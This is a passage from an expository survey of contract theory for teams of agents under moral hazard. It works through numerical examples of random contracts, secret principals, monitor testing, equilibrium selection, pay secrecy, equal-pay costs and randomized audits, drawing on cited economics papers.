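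In the contracts above, the shares don't depend on the advice. *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) lets the payments vary with it. The principal commits in advance to a random contract with two parts: a lottery over patterns of advice, and a payment for each agent that depends on the result and on what the principal advised every agent to do. Each agent hears only their own advice. They know the rules of the lottery, but they don't learn which payment applies to them until the work is over. Payments are never negative.

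In their example, success is worth 1 and effort costs each of two agents 0.4. The project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability 0.4 if one does, and never if neither does. The agents are complements, since the first to work adds 0.4 to the probability of success and the second adds 0.6.

With fixed pay, the principal earns nothing. Motivating both agents takes a bonus of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 each, or 4/3 in total, and motivating one agent takes a bonus of 1, the entire value of success. Joint advice can't help either, by the theorem for complements.

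A random contract can do this. The principal advises both agents to work, only agent 1 to work, or only agent 2 to work, each with probability 1/3. An agent gets a bonus of 2 if the project succeeds and the principal advised only that agent to work, and nothing otherwise.

- An agent who hears "work" has a 1/2 chance of being the only worker. The expected bonus from working is 1/2 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which covers the cost.
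- If that agent shirks, the bonus is lost for certain, because the project can't succeed when the only intended worker is idle.
- An agent who hears "shirk" can't earn a bonus and has no reason to work.

The principal earns 1 when both agents work, which happens with probability 1/3, and loses 0.4 on average when only one works, which happens with probability 2/3. The expected profit is therefore 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.4 = 1/15. Fixed pay earns 0, so the ratio of the two profits is infinite.

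The principal gains by choosing when to pay the bonus. When both agents are advised to work, one who shirks would still see the project succeed 40% of the time, so a bonus would partly reward shirking. When only one is advised to work, that agent gets nothing by shirking. The principal therefore pays the bonus only in the second case. The agents can't tell which case they are in, so the bonus motivates them in both, and they earn no rent.

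Making the single-worker cases rarer raises the profit further. If each has probability p, the bonus has to be (1 − p)/p and the profit is 0.2 − 0.4p:

| Probability of each single-worker case | Bonus | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.196 |

As p approaches 0, the profit approaches 0.2, the amount the principal would earn if effort were observable. It never reaches 0.2, because at p = 0 the principal would never pay the bonus. No best random contract therefore exists here, and Cacciamani and colleagues prove the same for another project.

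The bonuses are also far larger than the value of success. If the principal could never pay out more than the project earned, random pay would add nothing in this example. A firm would need reserves to make the promise believable, and on the rare occasions when it paid the bonus of 99, it would lose 98.

An algorithm can still find a contract whose profit is within any chosen amount of the best achievable. The problem is difficult because expected pay multiplies two unknowns, the probability of a pattern of advice and the payment attached to it. Cacciamani and colleagues treat the product as a single unknown, which turns the task into a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. They also cap each product at a large multiple of the probability, because otherwise the solution could include expected pay for advice that the principal never gives. Dividing each product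 by its probability then recovers the payments. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table that lists every combination of actions, but that table at least doubles with each extra agent, so the method suits small teams.

Random pay has no such value with a single agent under a classical condition: the agent has no private information before signing, is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and has a utility equal to the value of the pay minus a separate cost of effort. Take any contract that pays a lottery after some result. Replace the lottery with the fixed sum that the agent likes equally well. The agent's utility after each result is unchanged, so the incentives are too, and the fixed sum costs the principal no more than the lottery did on average. (If effort changed how the agent felt about risk, the replacement could alter the incentives.)

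In a team, this replacement means that an agent's pay no longer depends on the advice given to colleagues. In the example with p = 1/3, suppose an agent who hears "work" gets the same bonus for success whatever the other agent heard. That bonus would have to be 0.8, the agent would expect 0.56 from it instead of 0.4, and the principal would lose money.

### A secret principal among the partners

Pay that depends on secret advice can also help a partnership, which has no outside owner to absorb gains and losses. Rahman and Obara call such teams mediated partnerships because a mediator gives the advice. *Mediated Contracts and Mechanism Design* shows that their contracts are a special case of the mechanisms Roger Myerson described in 1982. The two classes are equivalent if the payments may include an extra lottery.

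*Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006), an early version of this work, illustrates the idea with a "secret principal". Most of the time, the mediator advises everyone to work and no extra money changes hands. Occasionally, the mediator picks one partner at random and secretly advises that partner to shirk. If the project then succeeds, the chosen partner pays each of the others a bonus.

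Suppose each of three partners can work at a cost of 1, which raises the probability of success by 0.3, and success is worth 9. If all three work, the surplus is 0.9 × 9 − 3 = 5.1. But a partner will work only if success pays them at least 1/0.3 = 3.33 more than failure, so motivating all three takes 10, and they have only 9 to share. An ordinary split can motivate at most two partners, for a surplus of 0.6 × 9 − 2 = 3.4. Independent mixing doesn't help, because each partner's work adds the same 0.3 whatever the others do.

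Now let the partners split the 9 equally and appoint a secret principal 3% of the time.

1. A partner who hears "work" gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from the equal share by working, which falls 0.1 short of the cost.
2. From that partner's point of view, the chance that someone else is the secret principal is 0.02/0.99, or about 2%. A bonus of 16.5 then adds 0.02/0.99 × 0.3 × 16.5 = 0.1, just enough.
3. The secret principal owes 33 if the project succeeds, against a share of 3, and so has every reason to follow the advice to shirk.

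The expected surplus is 5.05, and the payments balance in every outcome. If the partners appointed a secret principal only 0.3% of the time, the surplus would be within about 0.005 of the full 5.1, but the bonus would have to be 166.5.

In this scheme, one partner briefly acts as Holmstrom's outsider. The scheme also meets a more general condition. Rahman and Obara show that for every profitable way of shirking, there must be some pattern of behavior under which the results can be used to statistically rule out at least one partner as the shirker. Different patterns can work for different kinds of shirking, which is why secret advice can succeed where a fixed sharing rule fails. In the example, when partner 1 is the secret principal, partner 1 can't have caused an unusually high failure rate, because that partner was already meant to be idle.

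Limited liability is a serious obstacle. A secret principal expects to lose 18 after hearing the advice, and must be able to pay a net 30 if the project succeeds. The partners therefore have to sign before the draw. Each expects to gain 1.68 at that point, but still needs enough wealth to pay.

### Testing the monitor

A principal who can't observe effort might hire a monitor who can, but the monitor's own effort is just as hard to observe. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract for a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. The title is a question Alchian and Demsetz asked in 1972.

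In a draft with the same title, Rahman (2010) explains the contract with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Effort costs each of them 1. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked. If he rests, he learns nothing. Simple pay schemes fail:

- If Robinson gets a bonus for reporting that Friday worked, he reports that without looking.
- If he gets the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to look either.
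- If Friday always works, Robinson knows the right answer in advance and, again, doesn't look.

In Rahman's solution, the principal occasionally asks Friday to shirk without telling Robinson, and pays Robinson for reports that match what the principal asked Friday to do. Suppose the principal asks Friday to work 90% of the time and, independently, asks Robinson to monitor 10% of the time. When asked to monitor, Robinson gets 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. Friday gets 10 if the principal asked him to work and asked Robinson to monitor, and Robinson reports that Friday worked.

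If Robinson monitors, his expected pay is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves him 1 after the cost of his effort. If he rests and always gives the same report, he expects 1 whichever report he chooses, since 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both options leave him with 1, so he is willing to monitor and report truthfully. When Friday is asked to work, he has a 10% chance of earning 10 if he does, which covers the cost of his effort, and he earns nothing if he shirks.

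The principal expects to pay 1.1 for effort that costs 1 in total. If Friday works 99% of the time and Robinson monitors 1% of the time, the expected wage bill is 1.01, but the largest payments rise to 100. No payment is negative, so the scheme respects limited liability, though a cap on pay would limit how rare the checks could be. The principal also loses output when Friday shirks on request. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss by asking Friday to do something harmless but visible instead, such as changing the color of his socks.

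Organizations already use such tests. For example, Rahman mentions an agency that adds images of bombs to the X-ray screens its airport security staff watch, and shops that send in "mystery shoppers". On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, people who check image quality sometimes receive images whose quality is already known.

Rahman shows that the principal needs to deter only those deviations by the monitor that change the reports, and can do so by testing the monitor. If no pattern of results would ever reveal a deviation, then it produces exactly the same reports as real monitoring, so it still catches a worker who shirks.

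### Commitment, leaks and collusion

Under independent mixing, the principal has to honor only the announced shares. Secret advice requires more:

| Scheme | What has to be binding | What happens if agents see each other's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Joint advice, fixed pay | The shares and the odds of the lottery | In the running example, one agent always shirks |
| Random contract | The odds, and payments based on everyone's advice | In the example with a bonus of 2, both shirk whenever the principal wants both to work |
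| Secret principal | The odds, and large payments between partners | All three shirk whenever nobody is the secret principal |
| Testing the monitor | The odds, and payments based on the worker's instructions | Robinson reports without looking, and Friday can shirk |

The odds need protection because the principal can gain by secretly changing them. In the running example, a principal who secretly told both agents to work every time would earn 191.4 instead of 186.0, as long as they still believed in the lottery. But agents who suspected this would stop obeying, because each would expect to add only 20. The temptation is much stronger with a random contract, because a principal who always advised both agents to work would earn 1 each time and never owe a bonus. An independent mediator, or a machine that keeps a sealed record, could solve both problems.

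A record of the advice also matters for payment, because a principal who alone knew what Friday had heard could deny that Robinson's report matched it. Rahman shows that the scheme can succeed without verifiable advice if the principal asks Friday whether he worked. With a second worker, the principal can instead have Robinson make all the payments, including penalties for wrong reports. The payments then add up to zero, so the principal has nothing to gain by lying about the advice.

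Talk among the agents is sometimes harmless. A secret principal wants the others to shirk, because each one who does makes the payment of 33 less likely. The secret principal would therefore claim to have heard "work", so the others can't rely on that claim. Written advice that partners could show each other would be far more dangerous, and so would bribes. When one of the other partners shirks, the secret principal saves 9 on average and that partner loses only 4.85, so any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off.

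Robinson and Friday can collude more simply if Friday tells Robinson what the principal told him. Rahman gives alternative payments that leave Friday no reason to tell Robinson the truth, but concedes that Robinson could still buy the information. Adding more monitors may not help. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of guardians who watch one another and care only about money. If neighbors can bargain away punishments, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded.

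Agents can also ignore the advice. Rahman points out that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody follows it because nobody expects the others to. Agents may likewise ignore what they hear from one another, which offers some protection against collusion.

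## Checking the other equilibria a contract allows

The same shares may support several equilibria. The principal can suggest one, but the agents decide how to behave, so the principal should find the others and calculate the profit from each before offering the contract.

In the mixed contract for the running example, each agent gets 1/36 of the reward and works with probability 0.9. An agent who is sure the other will work gains only 20/36, or about 0.56, by working, which is less than the cost of 1, and so shirks. An agent who is sure the other will shirk gains 180/36 = 5 and so works. The contract therefore has two more equilibria, each with one agent working and the other shirking. In either one, the principal earns 170, compared with 183.6 from the mixed equilibrium and 180 from the best pure contract.

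The agents have no reason to avoid the equilibria in which one works and the other shirks. The worker gets 4 and the shirker gets 5, so if they take turns, each averages 4.5, the same as in the mixed equilibrium.

Every mixed contract in this model has this problem. As the opening section explained, any set of shares has at least one pure equilibrium, so a mixed equilibrium is never the only one. The principal can't earn more from a pure equilibrium than from the best pure contract, so any shares that allow a gain from mixing also allow an outcome without that gain.

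The best pure contract in the running example is much safer than the mixed one. With shares slightly above 1/20, an agent gains more than 1 by working even if the other works, and far more if the other shirks. Both therefore work whatever they expect the other to do, and the principal earns almost 180 for certain. The mixed contract does better on average only if the principal is at least 74% sure that the agents will randomize as suggested, instead of settling on an equilibrium where only one works.

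### Raising pay and making side agreements

The principal can slightly overpay an agent in a pure contract without changing what the agent does, but not in a mixed contract. If both shares rise from 1/36 to 1/35, an agent who expects the other to work 90% of the time now gains 36/35 from working and so works for certain, which means the equilibrium at 90% no longer exists.

A new mixed equilibrium exists nearby, in which each agent works 90.6% of the time, but the agents may not reach it. If agent 1 thinks that agent 2 works 95% of the time, agent 1's effort adds only 28 to the expected reward, which isn't enough at a share of 1/36, so agent 1 shirks. Agent 2 then does best by always working, which puts them in one of the pure equilibria. Babaioff and colleagues point out that agents who take turns choosing their best response end up in a pure equilibrium, and that no natural process of adjustment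 leads to a mixed one.

Agents who talk to each other can also upset a mixed contract by coordinating. If both agree to work for certain at shares of 1/36, each gets 200/36 − 1 = 4.56 instead of 4.5. Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium*, from 1959, rules this out by requiring that no group of agents can change its behavior together so that every member gains.

Babaioff and colleagues proved that an optimal mixed contract in which two or more agents randomize is never a strong equilibrium. The proof is short:

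1. An agent who randomizes is indifferent, and so would do equally well by working for certain while the others continue to randomize.
2. If all the randomizing agents work for certain, each has the same effort cost as in step 1, but the project is more likely to succeed.
3. Each has a positive share, so each gains.

Babaioff and colleagues cite a result from their earlier work that the best pure contract is a strong equilibrium. At the cheapest shares, each worker earns exactly what they would get by shirking alone. The reward for shirking is no higher when others shirk too, so a worker can't gain by joining a group of shirkers. Agents without a share can't gain by working.

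The side agreement would raise the principal's profit to 188.9, but the agents would find it hard to keep. Once one of them is sure to work, the other gets 5 by shirking and only 4.56 by keeping the promise. Aumann's definition still counts the agreement because it doesn't require that the agents would stick to it. By the same definition, the equilibria with a single worker are strong, since any change that benefits the worker would make the shirker worse off. So agents who can make deals have a joint reason to leave the equilibrium that the principal wants, but not the single-worker equilibria that she wants to avoid.

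If agents can coordinate, Babaioff and colleagues therefore suggest using pure contracts and accepting the loss. This loss is at most the price of purity, which is about 2.4% for two identical substitutes.

### Harsanyi's defense of mixed equilibria

Babaioff and colleagues cite a 1973 paper by John Harsanyi for the weakness of mixed equilibria, in which he also defends them. Harsanyi argued that each agent's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that agent can see, and each agent takes whichever action is best at the time. Agents need not be indifferent or toss coins, but their choices look random to colleagues who can't see the variation. As the variation shrinks, the frequencies of the agents' actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

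In the running example, suppose each agent's cost of effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and only that agent knows it. The principal offers each a share of 0.03. If the other agent works 90% of the time, an agent's effort adds 36 on average and is worth 0.03 × 36 = 1.08 to that agent. The agent therefore works whenever the cost is below 1.08, which is 90% of the time. No agent randomizes, and an agent is indifferent only when the cost is exactly 1.08. The principal earns 182.7, compared with 178.9 under the best contract in which the chosen agents always work.

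This is a good answer to the complaint that an indifferent agent has no reason to work at the right rate, but it does not remove the other equilibria. At a share of 0.03, it is still an equilibrium for one agent to always work and the other to always shirk, and the principal then earns 169.2. The agents also remain very sensitive to what they expect of each other. An agent who expects the other to work 91% of the time instead of 90% will work only 66% of the time.

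### When everyone may shirk

When efforts are complements, pure contracts are more vulnerable than mixed ones to unwanted equilibria. Suppose the expected reward is 10 if neither of two agents works, 30 if one does and 100 if both do, and effort costs each agent 1. The second worker adds 70, so the smallest shares that make both working an equilibrium are 1/70 each, and the principal expects to earn 97.1 if both work. But neither working is also an equilibrium under this contract, because an agent who works alone adds only 20, and a 1/70 share of that is less than the cost of effort.

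But an agent who expects the other to shirk would add only 20 by working, and 1/70 of that is 0.29. Both agents shirking is therefore also an equilibrium, as in the AND project of the opening section, although both would prefer that they both work. The principal earns only 9.7 in this equilibrium.

The principal can remove the bad equilibrium by giving one agent a share slightly above 1/20, which is enough to make that agent work whatever the other does. The other agent, knowing this, works for a share slightly above 1/70. The two shares add up to 6.4% of the reward instead of 2.9%, and profit falls by 3.6 to 93.6. This is worthwhile if the principal thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that both agents would otherwise shirk.

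### Why identical agents get unequal pay

The two agents are identical, yet one gets three and a half times as much as the other. Winter showed that the cheapest contract can include such inequality when the principal wants everyone working to be the only equilibrium, a requirement called unique implementation. Let Δ_k be the amount the k-th worker adds to the reward, and suppose it rises with k.

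1. If nobody working is not to be an equilibrium, some agent must want to work alone. That agent needs a share above c/Δ_1.
2. If that agent working alone is not to be an equilibrium either, someone else must want to join. The second agent needs a share above c/Δ_2.
3. The same argument applies at every stage, up to a share just above c/Δ_n for the last agent.

These shares are also enough. The first agent always works, the second works because the first does, and so on. Since Δ_k rises with k, every agent gets a different share. Winter proved that the cheapest contract must pay identical agents all different amounts exactly when returns to scale are increasing, as they are here. If agents are substitutes, the last worker adds the least, so paying everyone the same share, slightly above c/Δ_n, is enough to make each agent willing to work whatever the others do.

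Winter also found that tiny differences between agents can lead to large differences in pay. If one agent's effort in the example costs 1.001 and the other's costs 1, the principal should give the larger share to the second agent.

Ruling out other equilibria can also make unequal bonuses equal. In *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023) study projects in which every subtask must succeed and an agent who works always succeeds. Suppose effort costs 1, and two agents who shirk succeed with probabilities 1/2 and 2/3. Bonuses of 2 and 3 are enough to make both working an equilibrium. To make it the only equilibrium, the cheapest contract gives each agent a bonus of 3. The first agent, who is more productive, needs the extra 1 to be willing to work even if the other shirks, and with these numbers that happens to make the bonuses equal.

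Hoffman and colleagues use this to explain why basketball players of very different ability get the same playoff bonus. In the 2021–22 season, every player on the NBA championship team received $371,233. In their model, equal bonuses are optimal for a spread of ability close to the one in the league's statistics. That fit is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the league chose equal bonuses to rule out shirking. A wish for fairness would also explain them.

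### Using the agents' reports

If agents can see each other's effort, the principal can ask them to report it. Ching-to Albert Ma showed in 1988 that the principal can use these reports to remove the unwanted equilibria.

In a simple scheme for the project with rewards of 10, 30 and 100, the principal pays agent 1 slightly more than 1 if agent 2 reports that agent 1 worked, and gives agent 2 a share slightly above 1/70. If agent 2 is honest, both work and the principal earns about 97.6, more than with the cheapest shares. But agent 2 gains nothing by being honest. If agent 2 always reports that agent 1 shirked, neither works, so the scheme still has the bad equilibrium.

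The principal therefore has to make false reports unprofitable, and she can use the project's result to do this. Effort changes the odds of success, so she can let an agent dispute a report by accepting a bet on the result that is worth taking only if the report is false.

Collusion is another risk. In the simple scheme, both agents could shirk while agent 2 vouches for agent 1. They would then have about 1.14 to divide, compared with about 0.43 if both worked.

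### Keeping agents unsure of their rank

Winter's argument assumes that everyone knows everyone's pay. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, let the principal make private offers instead. Each agent knows how the principal draws the offers but sees only their own. In the example with rewards of 10, 30 and 100, the principal could draw one of these rows, with each share rounded up very slightly:

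| Probability | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/20 | 1/45 |
| 1/3 | 1/45 | 1/45 |
| 1/3 | 1/45 | 1/70 |

Both agents always work, and this is the only equilibrium:

- If agent 1 is offered 1/20, he works whatever agent 2 does.
- If agent 2 is offered 1/45, there is a 1/2 chance that agent 1 has 1/20 and will certainly work. Agent 2's effort therefore adds at least (20 + 70)/2 = 45 on average, so agent 2 works.
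- If agent 1 is offered 1/45, there is a 1/2 chance that agent 2 has 1/45 too and will work, so agent 1 also works.
- If agent 2 is offered 1/70, agent 1 must have 1/45 and will work, so agent 2 works as well.

The expected profit is 94.9, compared with 93.6 when the shares are public. If the principal adds more rows in which both get about 1/45, with offers that differ slightly so that the chain of reasoning continues, almost every offer is close to 1/45 and profit approaches 95.6.

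Uncertainty makes the agents cheaper to motivate, as it does with randomized effort, but here they are uncertain about each other's pay, and everyone works. An agent who is equally likely to add 20 or 70 needs 1/45, or 2.2%, while the average of 1/20 and 1/70 is 3.2%.

Halac and colleagues prove that with identical agents, the best scheme leads each agent to consider every ranking equally likely and, in the limit, pays them all the same. The savings grow quickly with team size. In the table, every subtask must succeed, effort costs 1, and an agent's subtask always succeeds with effort and succeeds half the time without it.

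| Agents | Total bonus if work by all is one of several equilibria | Only equilibrium, private offers | Only equilibrium, public pay | Only equilibrium, public and equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.3 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 25.8 | 62 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 100.1 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

With ten agents and public pay, the lowest-paid gets 2 and the highest-paid gets 1,024. With private offers, everyone gets about 10.

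If agents' effort costs differ, agents with higher costs get bonuses that are larger, but smaller relative to their costs. The principal tells agents their ranks only when the costs are far enough apart.

The scheme depends on secrecy. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove to each other what they were offered, the principal can do no better than with public pay. They suggest this is one reason many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay, and they warn that rules requiring transparency could increase inequality between similar workers. The warning applies to bonuses for a team's success when efforts are complements. It has little bearing on base salaries, and when efforts are substitutes, the principal gains nothing from secrecy because equal public shares are already enough.

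### What equal pay costs

A firm may have to pay the same share to every agent it motivates, even when unequal shares would be more profitable. It can still pay the other agents nothing. In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman and colleagues measure the lost profit by the *price of equality*, the largest ratio of the best profit without this rule to the best profit with it.

For XOS rewards, the price is provably Θ(log n / log log n), meaning that it grows in proportion to this ratio as the number of agents, n, increases. The upper bound holds even if agents have many possible actions, and the price can already grow this fast with additive rewards and agents who only work or shirk.

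An additive example with 43 agents shows where the loss comes from:

| Agents in the group | Each adds to the reward | Share each needs | Group's total reward | Group's total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 36 | 1/36 | 1/216 | 1 | 1/6 |

With unequal shares, the principal motivates everyone, pays out half of a reward of 3 and keeps 1.5. With equal shares, combining the groups is too expensive, because if the principal pays the first agent 1/6, paying 1/6 to any of the others costs more than they bring in. The best equal-pay contract motivates just one group and earns 0.83, so the principal earns 1.8 times as much with unequal shares.

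Adding a fourth group and adjusting the numbers in the same way requires 585 agents and raises the ratio only to about 2.3. For XOS rewards, equal pay can therefore be expensive, but the loss grows very slowly with team size. The result still holds, up to constant factors, if agents' pay may differ by a fixed factor, such as two. For subadditive rewards, the ratio can grow at least as fast as √n.

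Feldman and colleagues let the principal choose the equilibrium, so their bound doesn't measure the cost of equal pay in Winter's problem. In Winter's problem the agents are complements, and equal pay is expensive because everyone must get the top rate. In the two-agent example, both agents would need a rate slightly above 1/20, and profit would fall from 93.6 to 90.

### Making every equilibrium good when agents are substitutes

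When agents are substitutes, can only work or shirk, and all have a positive cost of effort, a very small increase in the shares of a pure contract is enough to rule out other equilibria. Suppose every member of a team adds something to the reward, and the contract gives each slightly more than the smallest share that makes working worthwhile when the rest of the team works. Each member adds at least as much to a smaller team as to the full one, so each prefers to work whatever the other members do. Everyone outside the team has no share and shirks. The contract therefore has only one equilibrium, even if the agents correlate their behavior.

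With more than two actions per agent, this no longer works. In the earlier example from Dütting and colleagues, agent 1 has a low-effort action and a better one, and agent 2 has a single action with a tiny effort cost, say 0.001. The best contract offers agent 1 a 0.32 share of the reward and agent 2 a 0.004 share. If agent 1 takes the better action and agent 2 works, the reward is 1 and the principal keeps 0.676.

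The same shares also allow an equilibrium in which agent 1 takes the cheap action and agent 2 shirks. By working, agent 2 would add only 1/8 to the reward instead of 1/4, so a share of 0.004 isn't enough to make agent 2 work. The reward is 7/16 and the principal keeps only 0.30. Raising both shares slightly leaves this equilibrium intact, but slightly more than doubling agent 2's share removes it. Agent 2 then always works, and agent 1, with a share just above 0.32, always takes the better action. The principal keeps about 0.67.

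In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems*, Dütting and colleagues prove in 2025 that larger shares protect the principal in every project with substitutes. Start from any pattern of behavior in which no agent would rather drop out altogether. Multiply every share by a factor γ greater than 1 and add a tiny amount to each, so that agents also take useful actions that cost them nothing. In *every* coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract, the expected reward is then at least

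½ · (1 − 1/γ) × the original expected reward.

Doubling the shares therefore guarantees at least a quarter of the original reward. The proof compares the new actions, T, with the original ones, S:

1. In the new equilibrium, no agent would gain by committing to their part of S instead. So what an agent's new actions add to the others' new actions, minus their cost divided by the agent's new share, is at least the same figure for the agent's old actions.
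2. Add this up over all agents. With substitutes, the contributions of the new actions come to at most f(T).
3. Also because agents are substitutes, the contributions that their old actions would make come to at least f(S) − f(T).
4. Nobody wanted to drop out of the original pattern, so the old costs divided by the old shares added up to at most f(S) on average. Divided by the new shares, they add up to at most f(S)/γ.
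5. Putting these together, f(T) is on average at least f(S) − f(T) − f(S)/γ, which rearranges to the bound.

The doubling step in Dütting and colleagues' earlier algorithm for agents with many actions guaranteed half of the reward only in pure equilibria. The new lemma also covers the long-run behavior of agents who learn from experience.

Dütting and colleagues show how to turn any pure contract into one that yields at least 1/224 of the original profit in every coarse correlated equilibrium. When larger shares would use up too much of the reward, they first drop some agents, as in their proof bounding the gain from mixing.

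This leads to an efficient algorithm that finds a pure contract within a constant factor of the best one, then adjusts the shares. In every coarse correlated equilibrium of the resulting contract, the principal earns at least a constant fraction of what any contract could earn in its best such equilibrium. If agents can only work or shirk, the algorithm needs only value queries.

The published constants are too large to help set a budget. Moving from the best coarse correlated equilibrium to a pure one can lose a factor of 112, and protecting the result against other equilibria can lose another factor of 224. Together, these losses can reach a factor of about 25,000, before counting the algorithm's own error. In the example with the cheap and better actions, however, careful changes to the shares cost the principal less than 1%.

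### Why this fails for XOS rewards

With XOS rewards, the principal may be unable to remove a bad equilibrium, however much it pays the agents. Dütting and colleagues give an example with n identical agents, here ten. One worker produces a reward of 0.2, two together also produce 0.2, and each further worker adds 0.1, so all ten produce 1. Effort costs each agent 0.005. If each agent gets 1/20 of the reward, all ten are willing to work, and the principal keeps 0.5.

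Suppose only one agent works. A second worker would add nothing, so no other agent would earn more by working, whatever share the principal promised. The paper proves that every contract for this project has an equilibrium with at most one worker, which earns the principal at most 0.2. With 100 agents, this equilibrium earns the principal at most 0.02, while the best equilibrium still earns 0.5.

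The proof fails at step 3. Each of the nine idle agents would add nothing alone, but together they would add 0.8. This cannot happen with substitutes, because a group then never adds more than the sum of what its members would add separately.

The agents themselves would prefer to leave this equilibrium. At shares of 1/20, an agent gets 0.01 by staying idle while one colleague works, and 0.045 when all ten work. Higher pay can't get all ten working, but talking might, because the agents can agree to start together and none gains by stopping once all ten are working.

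## Deciding whether to pay for better information about effort

A principal who can't observe effort can often learn something about it by checking some of the work, comparing agents or letting colleagues watch each other. The price of unaccountability limits what this information is worth. In the running example, even perfect information would add at most 18 to the best pure-strategy profit of 180.

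### When a signal is worth using

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmstrom 1979) shows that a principal who already pays for output gains from also tying pay to another signal if and only if the signal carries information about effort that output doesn't. To check this, the principal can take each combination of output and signal and divide its probability if the agent works by its probability if the agent shirks. The signal is useful if this ratio varies with the signal when output is held fixed.

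Incentives are expensive in the team model because of limited liability, not the agent's risk aversion as in Holmstrom's model, so the test for whether a signal saves money is different. The cheapest contract pays the agent only for the outcome whose probability rises by the largest factor when the agent works. If that factor is L and the cost of effort is c, the agent's expected pay is cL/(L − 1), so a signal saves money only if it raises L.

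When both agents work in the running example, the project succeeds with probability 80/81. If one of them shirked, it would succeed with probability 72/81, so L is 10/9 and each agent's expected pay is 10. Suppose a review finds evidence of neglect half the time if an agent shirked, and never if the agent worked. If the principal reviews successes and withholds the bonus when there is evidence, a shirker receives the bonus with probability 36/81. L doubles to 20/9, and each agent's expected pay falls to 1.82.

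The same review saves nothing if the principal carries it out only after failures, because the agent already gets nothing when the project fails and limited liability rules out a larger penalty. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that informative signals can be worthless for this reason. A firm that investigates only failures may find out who was at fault without reducing what it must pay to motivate effort.

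### When a colleague's result is informative

If each agent has a separate, visible result, the principal could also compare those results. Holmstrom's 1982 paper on teams showed that such comparisons are useful only as a source of information, and that competition has no value in itself. One agent's pay should depend on another's result only if that result helps to reveal the first agent's effort.

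It does so when a common shock affects both. Suppose two salespeople each have a cost of effort of 1. Half the time demand is strong, and both succeed whatever they do. Half the time it is weak, and each succeeds with probability 0.8 with effort and 0.2 without. If the second salesperson works, the first one's effort has these effects:

| First salesperson | Second salesperson | Probability if the first works | Probability if the first shirks | Ratio |
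|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

If pay depends only on the agent's own result, L is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and expected pay is 3. If the principal pays only an agent who succeeds while the other fails, L is 4 and expected pay falls to 1.33. A colleague's failure proves that demand was weak, which is when success is the strongest evidence of effort. Observing demand directly would not reduce expected pay any further.

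If demand were always weak, the ratio for a success would be 4 regardless of the colleague's result, so the comparison would add no information. With risk-averse agents it would do harm, because it would expose each to the other's luck. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (1982) similarly proves that without a common shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, gives exact conditions under which a principal should use independent contracts, should pay by rank, or can reach the first best.

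Relative pay also gives agents a reason to collude. In the example, the bonus has to be 16.7, and each salesperson nets 0.33 if both work and 1.33 if both shirk. Either could gain by breaking a pact to shirk, but salespeople who deal with each other every month might keep it. Glover warns that with risk-averse agents, the best contracts of this type typically have several equilibria, including some that the agents prefer to the intended one.

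A partnership can also use comparisons. *How to share it out* (2017) finds that even a noisy ranking of members' efforts can overcome the team problem. In the earlier partnership whose output is the sum of two efforts, suppose that working 0.1 harder makes a partner 2.5 percentage points more likely to rank first. If the top-ranked partner takes the whole output, an effort of 1 is best for each partner whatever the other does. The partners get the full surplus of 1 on average, without fines or an outsider, though one of them receives none of the output.

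### Auditing at random

In *Combinatorial agency with audits*, Eidenbenz and Schmid (2009) add audits to the standard team model. The principal randomly picks some of the agents she pays and checks their effort, at a cost of κ per audit. In a computing grid, for instance, the server might recompute a client's subtask. An agent she catches shirking loses the bonus, and everyone else gets the usual share if the project succeeds.

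If the principal audits agent i with probability π, a shirker keeps the share only with probability 1 − π. The smallest share that motivates agent i is therefore

α_i = c_i / [f(S) − (1 − π) · f(S without i)].

In the running example, auditing one of the two agents at random lowers each agent's share from 1/20 to 1/110. Before audit costs, this raises profit from 180 to 196.4, while auditing both would raise it only to 198. Sampling makes sense because the first audit adds 16.4 to profit and the second adds only 1.6.

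The principal can also audit less than one agent on average. The table shows the best audit rate at different costs.

| Cost of an audit, κ | Probability of auditing each agent | Profit after audit costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or less | 1 | 196.2 or more |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 193.9 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 188.9 |
| 22.5 | 0.11 | 185.0 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 182.2 |
| 90 or more | 0 | 180 |

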